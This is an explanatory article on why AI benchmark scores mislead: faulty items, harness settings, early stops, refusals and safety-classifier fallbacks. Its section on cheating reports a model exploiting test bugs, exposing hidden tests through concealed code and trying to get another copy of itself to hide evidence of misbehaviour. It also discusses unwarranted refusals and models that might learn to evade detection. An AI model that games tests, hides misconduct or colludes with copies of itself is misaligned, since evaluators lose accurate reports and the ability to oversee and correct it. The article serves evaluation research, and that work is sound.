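BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden passes and failures from each model's two abilities and the properties of each item. A simpler method, which uses a model's overall benchmark score as a rough estimate of how it will do on each question, correctly predicted 70%. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their performance on randomly chosen hidden items. The average is therefore the better choice for picking the model that will do best on more questions from the same mixture. Estimating the abilities separately is worth the extra effort when the goal is to learn what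 kind of question a model fails, or whether a "safety" failure is really a failure to understand.

All 100 models came out by March 2025, and Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Some researchers avoid this dependence by rating in advance what each item demands. The dimensions also depend on how answers are graded. If a model declines a mathematics question and the grader records a failure, the fit lowers its estimated reasoning ability just as it would for a wrong answer, although some IRT models treat an omitted answer as a separate outcome.

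## Reading items and transcripts for faults, early stops and cheating

In a table of passes and failures, a question with a wrong answer key can look much like a very hard one. To tell them apart, researchers usually have to read the question. If they are testing an agent, which may take hundreds of steps before it fails, they also have to read the transcript. They call this work *coding*, meaning sorting material into categories.

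### A procedure for coding failures

The steps are much the same for any benchmark:

1. Draw a random sample of the failed items, or take all of them if there are few. Add some passed items.
2. Check each item and its answer key. Work out what a correct answer would be before looking at the model's.
3. Check the grader. It should accept the reference answer and a correct answer in a different form, and reject an empty one.
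4. Read the transcript, from the instructions to whatever ended the run.
5. Assign one cause from a written list.
6. Have a second reader code a share of the sample without seeing the first reader's labels.
7. Report how often each cause occurred and how well the two readers agreed.

The sample has to be random to represent all the failures. If 20 of 50 randomly chosen failures come from faulty items, the estimate is 40%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Someone who reads only the suspicious items will find more faults per hour but can't tell how common they are. The sample should also include passed items, because faults can let a model pass items it should fail. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks.

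Step 4 needs a complete record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider at once, which can make it hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. Without the full instructions, a reader can't tell whether an agent broke a rule. The record should also include the grader's input and decision, and the reason the run ended, which could be the agent's own choice, a step limit, a timeout or a cap on cost.

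Step 5 is where most of the judgement comes in, because a single run often contains several problems. A workable rule is to consider the test before the model. If the answer key is wrong, the item would have scored zero however well the model worked. A written list might look like this:

| Cause | Sign in the item or transcript | Check that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty item or grader | The key contradicts the instructions, or the grader rejects a sound answer | Correct the fault and regrade the stored answer |
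| Faulty harness | A tool crashes, a file is missing, or earlier steps drop out of the model's input | Repair the harness and rerun the item |
| Too small a budget | A limit ends the run while the model is still working | Raise the limit |
| Stopping early | The model ends the run with budget left and work undone | Take away the option to end the run |
| Disallowed shortcut | The model finds the answer or the hidden tests instead of doing the task | Close the loophole and rerun the item |
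| Missing capability | The model makes a real attempt at a sound item and gets it wrong | Repeated runs fail in the same way, and no other cause fits |

Refusals, blocks, abstentions and deliberate failure also belong on the list, though they need other kinds of evidence. Missing capability comes last because a reader mostly identifies it by ruling out the other causes.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, reading some transcripts, and gradually turning the question into specific conditions for applying a label. The final wording then needs testing on transcripts that weren't used to write it. Otherwise, readers may agree only because they wrote the rules to fit the transcripts they were labeling.

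Raw agreement flatters the readers when one cause dominates. Suppose two readers code the same 50 failures and agree on 40. Each of them assigns 35 to missing capability, 10 to faulty items and 5 to early stops. Readers who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two fixed readers, subtracts this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.57$$

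Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa makes the same correction for three or more readers, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for deciding whether to release a system. In the example, alpha is also about 0.57, below all three minimums despite 80% raw agreement. These thresholds are conventions, but readers can't judge how reliable the labels are if a report gives no chance-corrected figure. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, chosen to cover the main failure modes rather than at random, and 26 of them reported no such figure.

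### Finding suspect items from the response table

Nobody can read 20,000 items closely, so reviewers have to choose which to read first. An item that weak models pass and strong models fail is a good candidate, because that pattern suggests the item is faulty. When an item is hard but sound, the few models that pass it tend to be the strong ones.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned that sign into a score. They used a version of the IRT curve with a floor $c_i$ and a ceiling $d_i$:

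$$P(y_{mi} = 1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

The ceiling is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model will match the answer key. With $d_i = 1$ the curve climbs towards certainty as ability rises. With $d_i = 0$ it falls from $c_i$ towards zero. If $c_i = 0.8$ and $a_i = 1$, for example, a model two units below $b_i$ matches the key about 70% of the time and a model two units above it only about 10%. Land and Bikel first estimated every model's ability from items that followed the general ranking. They then fitted each item twice, once with each ceiling, and took the difference in fit:

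$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when the curve fits the results better. A positive $\Delta\ell_i$ means the falling curve fits better, so the item goes on the list for checking.

They applied this to the answers of 114 models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the 200 items with the highest values, 95% had a wrong key. Of all 874 items with a positive value, 81% had either a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the items that the method didn't flag. A much simpler method ranked items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, and 91.5% of its top 200 items had a wrong key. An evaluator who doesn't want to use IRT could start with that ranking.

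The verdicts on which keys were wrong came from another language model, GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, so an item on which strong models share a mistake could count as mislabelled. The method also missed many faults. About 19,000 items were in the analysis, and the 3% of unflagged items that were faulty or disputable come to roughly 550, against about 700 that the method caught. Because the method needs models to disagree, Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. They examined separately those where the shared answer contradicted the key.

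The same list of mislabeled items can also reveal a model whose score is too high. In the study, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the incorrect answer keys on 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for comparable models. Training on the benchmark's answers would produce this pattern, but so would tuning the model too closely to the benchmark, and the response data can't distinguish the two.

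### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and it must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The programmers who fixed the original problem wrote those tests to check their particular fix.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they raised. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

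The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which were chosen because o3 struggled with them. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. Nobody audited 362 of the 500 tasks, so the overall share of faulty tasks could be higher than 16.4%, but it is very unlikely to be 59.4%. The 59.4% figure is still the relevant one for explaining a low score, because a task that o3 struggled with was more likely than not to be defective.

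The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required details missing from the description. In one task, which involves changing a diagram-drawing tool, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't contain that name, so a working solution that names the function differently fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover all three bugs that the original fix addressed. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two.

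OpenAI built this benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove such faults, so even three reviewers can miss them. Reading models' failed attempts shows reviewers reasonable solutions that the tests reject, which the item alone doesn't show.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model had evidently learned about a later release of the software in training, because its written reasoning mentions that the parameter appeared in about version 4.1. With the right prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some original fixes from memory. A failure on a faulty task may therefore only mean that a model hadn't memorised the solution.

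OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this audit, which used a different sampling method. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. Only those 286 were reviewed more closely, in two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task. The first review counted 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731) and the second 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The 445 unflagged tasks did not receive either review, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

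The best model had passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, more than the share OpenAI considers sound. It must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% of the benchmark, or at least 14% by the engineers' count. Some faults help models, because a test that checks too little will accept an incomplete fix. But reviewers named this as the main problem for only 4.1% of tasks in one review and 9.4% in the other, so models also passed some of the unfair tasks. They may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement, or the reviewers may have been too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions another way to pass, reporting that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history.

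An audit of τ-Bench Airline shows how much faulty items can lower a score. In this benchmark, an agent deals with a simulated customer under a written company policy. Kirgis and colleagues searched for tasks that fewer than 5% of runs passed and that more capable agents failed relatively often, a rougher version of the IRT warning sign. Language models then judged whether each answer deserved to pass, without seeing the benchmark's grade, and the researchers checked every flagged task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

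Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is the chance that an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five. The two averages imply that the agents scored about 1.6% on the faulty half. Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails will always raise the average, so the evidence that the tasks were faulty comes from the manual check, not from the rise.

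### When the harness causes the failure

On its launch day, 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. The Standard harness lets every model keep only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it grows too long, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

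The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing like with like makes the gap slightly smaller at the highest setting and larger at the one below:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

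With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected Astra's score, but in the Standard harness its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Anyone who concluded from the 17.5% alone that Astra couldn't work out unfamiliar games would have been badly wrong.

OpenAI had found the same problem earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the transcripts were misleading. Its researchers read some of the model's games and saw it think for a long time about each move but make little progress, which looked like a lack of ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this to two features of the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and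 summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output text. OpenAI was defending its own product and published a single combined result for the two changes, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later measured a larger gap with Astra.

ARC Prize doesn't regard the Standard harness as faulty, because it wants to compare all models through the same minimal interface and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. A low score there fairly reflects how well a model manages with only its own notes, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model can learn the games at all. The comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own coverage, notes that the 7.8%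 came from the Standard harness.

### A dispute over impossible puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported study from Apple, provoked an argument over whether a fall in accuracy shows inability. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made them steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy was high for small stacks but fell to zero for larger ones. When the puzzles became very hard, the models also began to reason less, even though they had tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in reasoning.

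Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The reply contained errors, and Lawsen later said he had written it partly as a joke, but it proposed other causes for the zeros. A stack of $N$ discs takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every one, so a long solution might not fit within the output limit. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one correctly.

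The arithmetic supports the first objection only for tall stacks. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 discs need around 82,000 tokens, which is more than the study's limit of 64,000. But ten discs need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and accuracy had already collapsed by that height. The program shows that the models knew the method, but the study tested whether they could carry out a long procedure without a slip. Either ability could reasonably count as "solving the Tower of Hanoi", and much of the dispute comes from that ambiguity.

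Lawsen also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Under these rules, six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three. The study still marked models wrong for failing to find a solution, so those zeros are not evidence about reasoning. However, the study also reported failures on the version with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

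In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a third group, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, reran the puzzles. When they restricted the river crossing to solvable cases, models handled instances with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages. The river crossing collapse was therefore largely a product of the test, while the Tower of Hanoi collapse partly reflected a real weakness of those models. The averages looked the same in both cases, and separating the two causes required checking each puzzle's solvability and length.

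### Runs that end too soon

An agent usually decides when to finish, and it can stop too early. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, asks agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch. It reports that every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that the work was complete or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. OpenAI then built a second harness that removed the option to end the run early and prompted the model to work in small steps.

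OpenAI's o1 went from 13.2% to 24.4%, and the smaller o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, so o1 overtook it. Much of o1's original shortfall came from how it managed its time, not from an inability to do the tasks. The harness changed both the prompt and the option to stop, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Claude's lower score shows that a change that helps one model may hinder another.

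An early stop is easy to spot if the harness records how each run ended and how much budget was left. The reason for it is harder to establish. The agent may have wrongly assessed the task as complete, or it may have run into an obstacle in the test. Some agents also stop working on the task without explanation, which evaluators sometimes classify as a refusal.

Obstacles in the test are common. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks, and used a language-model tool called Docent to search 1,634 of the transcripts for six kinds of event:

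- breaking an explicit instruction
- failing to use a tool properly
- recovering from an error
- checking one's own work
- meeting a barrier in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file
- taking a shortcut

Agents met at least one barrier in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. On the two benchmarks where the researchers measured it, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of the failures. Some failures count toward both percentages, and neither percentage measures how many failures the problem caused. On two coding benchmarks, nearly every run included at least one failed tool call, whether or not the run succeeded, so a failed call alone doesn't explain why a run failed.

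Kirgis and colleagues advise counting how often an event occurs in successes as well as in failures. The simplest comparison is a risk ratio. If agents succeed in 30% of runs with a crashed browser and 60% of runs without one, the ratio is 0.5. This ratio doesn't prove that crashes cause failures, because harder tasks may involve more browsing and so more crashes. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that corrected an error midway were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed, but stronger models are probably better both at correcting errors and at the rest of the task. Repairing the browser and rerunning the same tasks would be a much better test of whether crashes cause failures.

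Kirgis and colleagues also built a broader taxonomy from hundreds of agent transcripts and the published reports of testing organisations. It separates causes that make a score too low, such as missing tools, strict graders and unwarranted refusals, from those that make it too high, such as finding the answers online or altering the grading code. A third group covers harm that the score doesn't reflect, such as a refund of double the correct amount. The category of some causes depends on what claim the score is used to support. A tight limit on text makes a score misleading as a measure of an agent's general skill at breaking into computers, but it is a legitimate part of the test if the claim is about how the agent performs under that limit.

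### Cheating and the score that follows

Shortcuts normally raise a score, but they can also lower it, because many evaluators mark a run in which the model cheated as a failure. A zero given for cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

METR measures a model by its *50% time horizon*, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* defines as the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the AI agent completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than from any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model revealed the hidden tests with code it had hidden in its intermediate submissions.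 In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

The result depends almost entirely on what one does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

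Each treatment of the runs in which the model cheated assumes something about how it would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures gives the model's true horizon only if it would have failed those tasks, and counting them as successes does so only if it would have solved them all. Leaving them out works only if the tasks it cheated on were otherwise typical. Doing so also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model, and this is why the interval is so wide.

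METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest is about 24 times larger. METR did conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks, but it based that on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. (OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, and that readers shouldn't treat the arrangement as formal oversight.)

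METR thinks the wording of the task and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions don't clearly forbid a method, a reader who labels it cheating is partly recording a flaw in the instructions. Closing the loophole, stating the rule and rerunning the task is a more informative test.

### How far to trust automated readers

People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators increasingly have language models do it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this is reasonable even where the models are unreliable as agents, because looking for one kind of behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps. The available checks suggest that automated readers are good at finding possible problems but less good at deciding why something failed.

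In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the agent-assisted review and the engineers reached broadly similar totals, but their categories overlapped in only 74% of the cases that the agents had flagged. The engineers more often assigned several faults to one task. The 74% may overstate independent agreement, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion and before assigning a label. The automated review's smaller count, which OpenAI treats as a sign of caution, is equally a sign that the review missed faults.

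How well raters agree depends on the type of question. For his survey, Caban coded the 55 papers himself and had three language models code them independently. The four raters reached an alpha of 0.834 on whether a paper reported any agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Whether the statistic suited the paper's design took more judgement, and the share of papers that a rater faulted ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Similarly, deciding whether a browser crash caused a failure takes more judgement than deciding whether the browser crashed.

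Most validation looks only at the cases a tool has flagged. Kapoor and colleagues examined a sample of Docent's flagged transcripts by hand, which measures the share of flags that are correct (*precision*). Measuring the share of real cases that a tool finds (*recall*) also requires reading transcripts it did not flag. For a rare event such as an agent deleting a database, a missed case matters more than a false alarm, which a person can dismiss in a minute. Both kinds of error bias an estimate of how often each cause occurs.

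Even a perfect reader can code only what the transcript contains. In GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle games, the recorded moves were consistent with a weak model, and the model could not see the deleted reasoning. Some providers also hide the reasoning from evaluators, as in the harness where Astra scored 99.9%. Even when the reasoning is available, it may leave out the cause. GPT-5.2 happened to write down what it remembered about the later software release, but a model that used the same memory without mentioning it would have left a transcript that looked like good engineering.

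Cheating is the hardest cause to rule out by reading transcripts, because a model may hide it. METR found that Sol reasoned a lot about its test environment, and in some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because a developer that can see such conduct would probably also notice something worse. It would worry more about a future model with much cleaner transcripts, because it would be unclear whether that model had learned to behave better or to avoid detection. METR says that tests before release can't settle this question, because answering it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

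## Counting refusals and blocked requests

A blocked request is easier to spot than hidden cheating, because the software normally returns a signal when a safety classifier stops a model. The evaluator still has to decide whether to score the item zero, leave it out or let another model answer it, and these choices can give very different results for the same run.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one language model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that both have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different safeguards. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers that detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, attempts to train a rival model on its answers, and work that could speed up frontier AI development.

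When a classifier fired in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app told the user. Through the API, which programs use to reach the model, the default was to return no answer, although evaluators could turn on the same fallback. The API labels these events "refusals", and most evaluators do too. But a classifier separate from the model made the decision, so the published "refusal rates" for Fable 5 mainly measure how often requests were blocked.

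Evaluators dealt with this in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before the launch, switched fallback on and counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest of any model, with fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also gives scores with fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Vals AI published another set that counted every block as a failure. Evaluators on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, reported separately on the tasks Fable 5 completed by itself. ARC Prize ran no verified tests because Anthropic insisted on keeping every user's prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have exposed ARC Prize's private questions.

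A blended score understates the new model's lead over its fallback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, just over 7 points more than Opus 4.8, but it fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 answered those questions in both cases, so the lead must come almost entirely from the other 91%, where Fable 5 was ahead by about 8 points on average.

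The two ways of counting differed most on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, second among the models Vals AI had tested. With blocks counted as failures, it scored 55.56%, which would rank it 94th.

If both scores come from the same answers, they also give a range for the share of questions the classifiers blocked. The classifiers blocked at least 37.62%, the difference between the scores, because Opus 4.8 answered that share correctly after a block. They blocked at most 44.44%, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.56% correctly on its own. The remaining 6.82% ended in a wrong answer from one model or the other. Even if Fable 5 gave all of those wrong answers, it was right on 55.56 / (55.56 + 6.82), or 89%, of the questions that reached it. A reader who saw only the 55.56% would think the model was mediocre at science.

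Under the stricter count, the score in one subject collapsed, but Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

### Working through SRE Bench

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes tests of it with two fallback models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Classifiers interfered most on SRE Bench, where a fallback model took part in 195 of the 262 tasks. SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The score was 22.90% with fallback and 10.69% when Vals AI counted those 195 tasks as failures.

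Multiplying each score by 262 gives 60 solved tasks and 28. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 tasks by itself, out of the 67 in which no fallback took place, and a fallback model contributed to another 32. The two published scores are enough to work out several more figures:

| Figure | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 22.9% | 60 / 262 | How often a customer gets a solved task with fallback switched on |
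| 10.7% | 28 / 262 | Roughly how often a customer gets one with fallback switched off |
| 41.8% | 28 / 67 | How often Fable 5.1 solved the tasks that no classifier interrupted |
| 16.4% | 32 / 195 | How often Fable 5.1 and its fallbacks together solved the interrupted tasks |
| 10.7% to 85.1% | 28 / 262 to 223 / 262 | How often Fable 5.1 would have solved the tasks with nothing blocked |

(The 10.7% is only rough as a forecast for customers without fallback, because an agent might get past a block by trying again.)

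The range in the last row comes from assuming the worst and then the best about the blocked tasks. Let $s$ be the number of items the model solved without a block, $b$ the number of blocked items and $N$ the total. The share $C$ that the model would have solved with nothing blocked must satisfy

$$\frac{s}{N} \le C \le \frac{s+b}{N}$$

The lower limit assumes Fable 5.1 would have failed all 195 blocked tasks, and the upper limit assumes it would have solved them all, for a total of 28 + 195 = 223. The distance between the limits is always $b/N$, the share of items blocked, which is 74 points on SRE Bench. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, only 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback, and the same calculation gives 79.0% to 87.6%, a range narrow enough to be useful. Vals AI reports a margin of ±2.60 points for the SRE Bench score of 22.90%. That margin matches one standard error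 for 262 tasks, so it leaves out the uncertainty from blocking.

It is tempting to take 41.8% as Fable 5.1's real ability, since it leaves the classifiers out of the picture. That would be right only if the blocked tasks were about as hard for the model as the rest. If $q$ is the unknown rate at which it would have solved the blocked tasks, its rate on the full benchmark is

$$C = \frac{67}{262} \times 0.418 + \frac{195}{262} \times q$$

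With $q$ at 20% the total is 26%, and with $q$ at 60% it is 55%.

$q$ could plausibly be lower or higher than 41.8%. Classifiers check an agent repeatedly as it works, so they have more chances to block it on a long task. If the chance of a block were 2% at every step, 82% of ten-step tasks would finish without one, but only 13% of hundred-step tasks would. The unblocked tasks would then be mostly short ones, which tend to be easier, and 41.8% would be too high an estimate of $q$. But Anthropic aims its classifiers at subjects where it considers the model unusually strong, so Fable 5.1 might have done better on the blocked tasks than on the others.

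The 16.4% success rate on interrupted tasks doesn't settle this, because those tasks may have been harder, the fallback models may have been weaker, or changing models partway through may have hurt performance. A better check is to run all 262 tasks on another model that no classifier interrupts. If it solves the 67 and the 195 at about the same rate, the two groups are probably about equally hard, and 41.8% becomes more credible.

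An evaluator can also narrow the range by making assumptions. If Fable 5.1 would have done at least as well on the blocked tasks as the fallback models did, the lower limit rises from 10.7% to 22.9%. This assumption seems likely to hold because Anthropic chose less capable models as fallbacks, but it leaves the upper limit at 85.1%. Statistical models of missing answers can narrow the range further, but they require stronger assumptions.

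### Figures that don't add up

Agents' Last Exam reported its results in a more informative way, but the published figures contradict one another. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, describe a benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks that over 250 professionals helped to develop, many of them drawn from their own completed projects. The article in The Batch gives these results for Fable 5:

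- It "refused" about 35% of the tasks.
- It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself.
- The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8.
- The combined rate was 22.0%.

If 35% of tasks were diverted, the combined rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% requires a diverted share of about 15%, or between 13% and 18% after allowing for rounding in the published figures. The 35% may count something broader than diverted tasks, or the rates may cover different sets of tasks. The article doesn't explain the difference, so the 35% can't safely be combined with the other figures.

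With that reservation, the results include a version of the check suggested for SRE Bench. The article reports that Fable 5 scored 22.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%, apparently on the same unblocked tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% overall, so the unblocked tasks were about as hard as the full set, at least for that model. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% on the unblocked tasks, close to the 17.6% on diverted ones. So the lower rate for Fable 5 after a diversion is probably due more to the weaker model that took over than to harder tasks.

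The zero reported in Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* is close to the average for that tier. Sun and colleagues found that mainstream agents fully passed under 1% of its tasks on average, so neither blocked requests nor a weakness of Fable 5 is needed to explain the score.

### The same weights under other safeguards

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 can show how much Fable 5's classifiers lower its scores, because the two models share the same weights. Anthropic reports that their scores are broadly comparable where the classifiers don't trigger, and that Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 where they do. On tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8. Someone who tested only Fable 5 on these tasks would conclude that the new model had hardly improved on Opus 4.8. That is true of the public product, but it badly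 understates what the underlying model can do, which matters if someone defeats the classifiers or steals the weights.

Differences also appear on tests that aren't about dangerous skills. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through, and that Anthropic attributes Fable 5's slightly lower score than Mythos 5 to this. The explanation is plausible, but most outside evaluators couldn't repeat the comparison because they had no access to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 may also decline some requests itself, so its scores may differ slightly from those of a model with every safeguard removed.

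Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later released it again with added safeguards. Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmarks, tested both releases. On APEX-SWE, a test of software work, the model's score for connecting systems fell from 61.33% to 59.33%, and its score for debugging from the records of running software fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On another Mercor benchmark, it solved 243 of 480 tasks, down from 246.

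Mercor attributes the lost points to the safeguards, but it also suggests that the new release struggles with diagnosis. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because a classifier that mistook system logs for signs of a cyberattack would cause the same drop even if the model were as good at diagnosis as before. Counting the blocked requests in each release would show which explanation fits, as would rerunning the affected tasks on the same weights without the added safeguards.

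### What else changes the refusal rate

The same model can have very different refusal rates in different harnesses. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks and collected 10,552 transcripts. On SpatialBench-Verified, 49.3% of runs in the Pi harness ended in a refusal, compared with 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Pi had the higher rate on every benchmark LatchBio tried. With Opus 5, Claude Code had the higher rate on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so Pi doesn't consistently produce more refusals across models. LatchBio doesn't explain the difference. The two harnesses may give the model different instructions or send different parts of the data to the classifier.

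The timing of the blocks suggests that a task's data can help trigger them. On biosecurity tasks, most blocks came almost immediately, which suggests that the classifier was reacting to the question. On LatchBio's other benchmarks, most came after the model had started the analysis. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these mid-analysis blocks, the model had opened a file in a format that biologists use for gene-activity data. A harness that printed more of such a file into the conversation could plausibly trigger more blocks on the same task.

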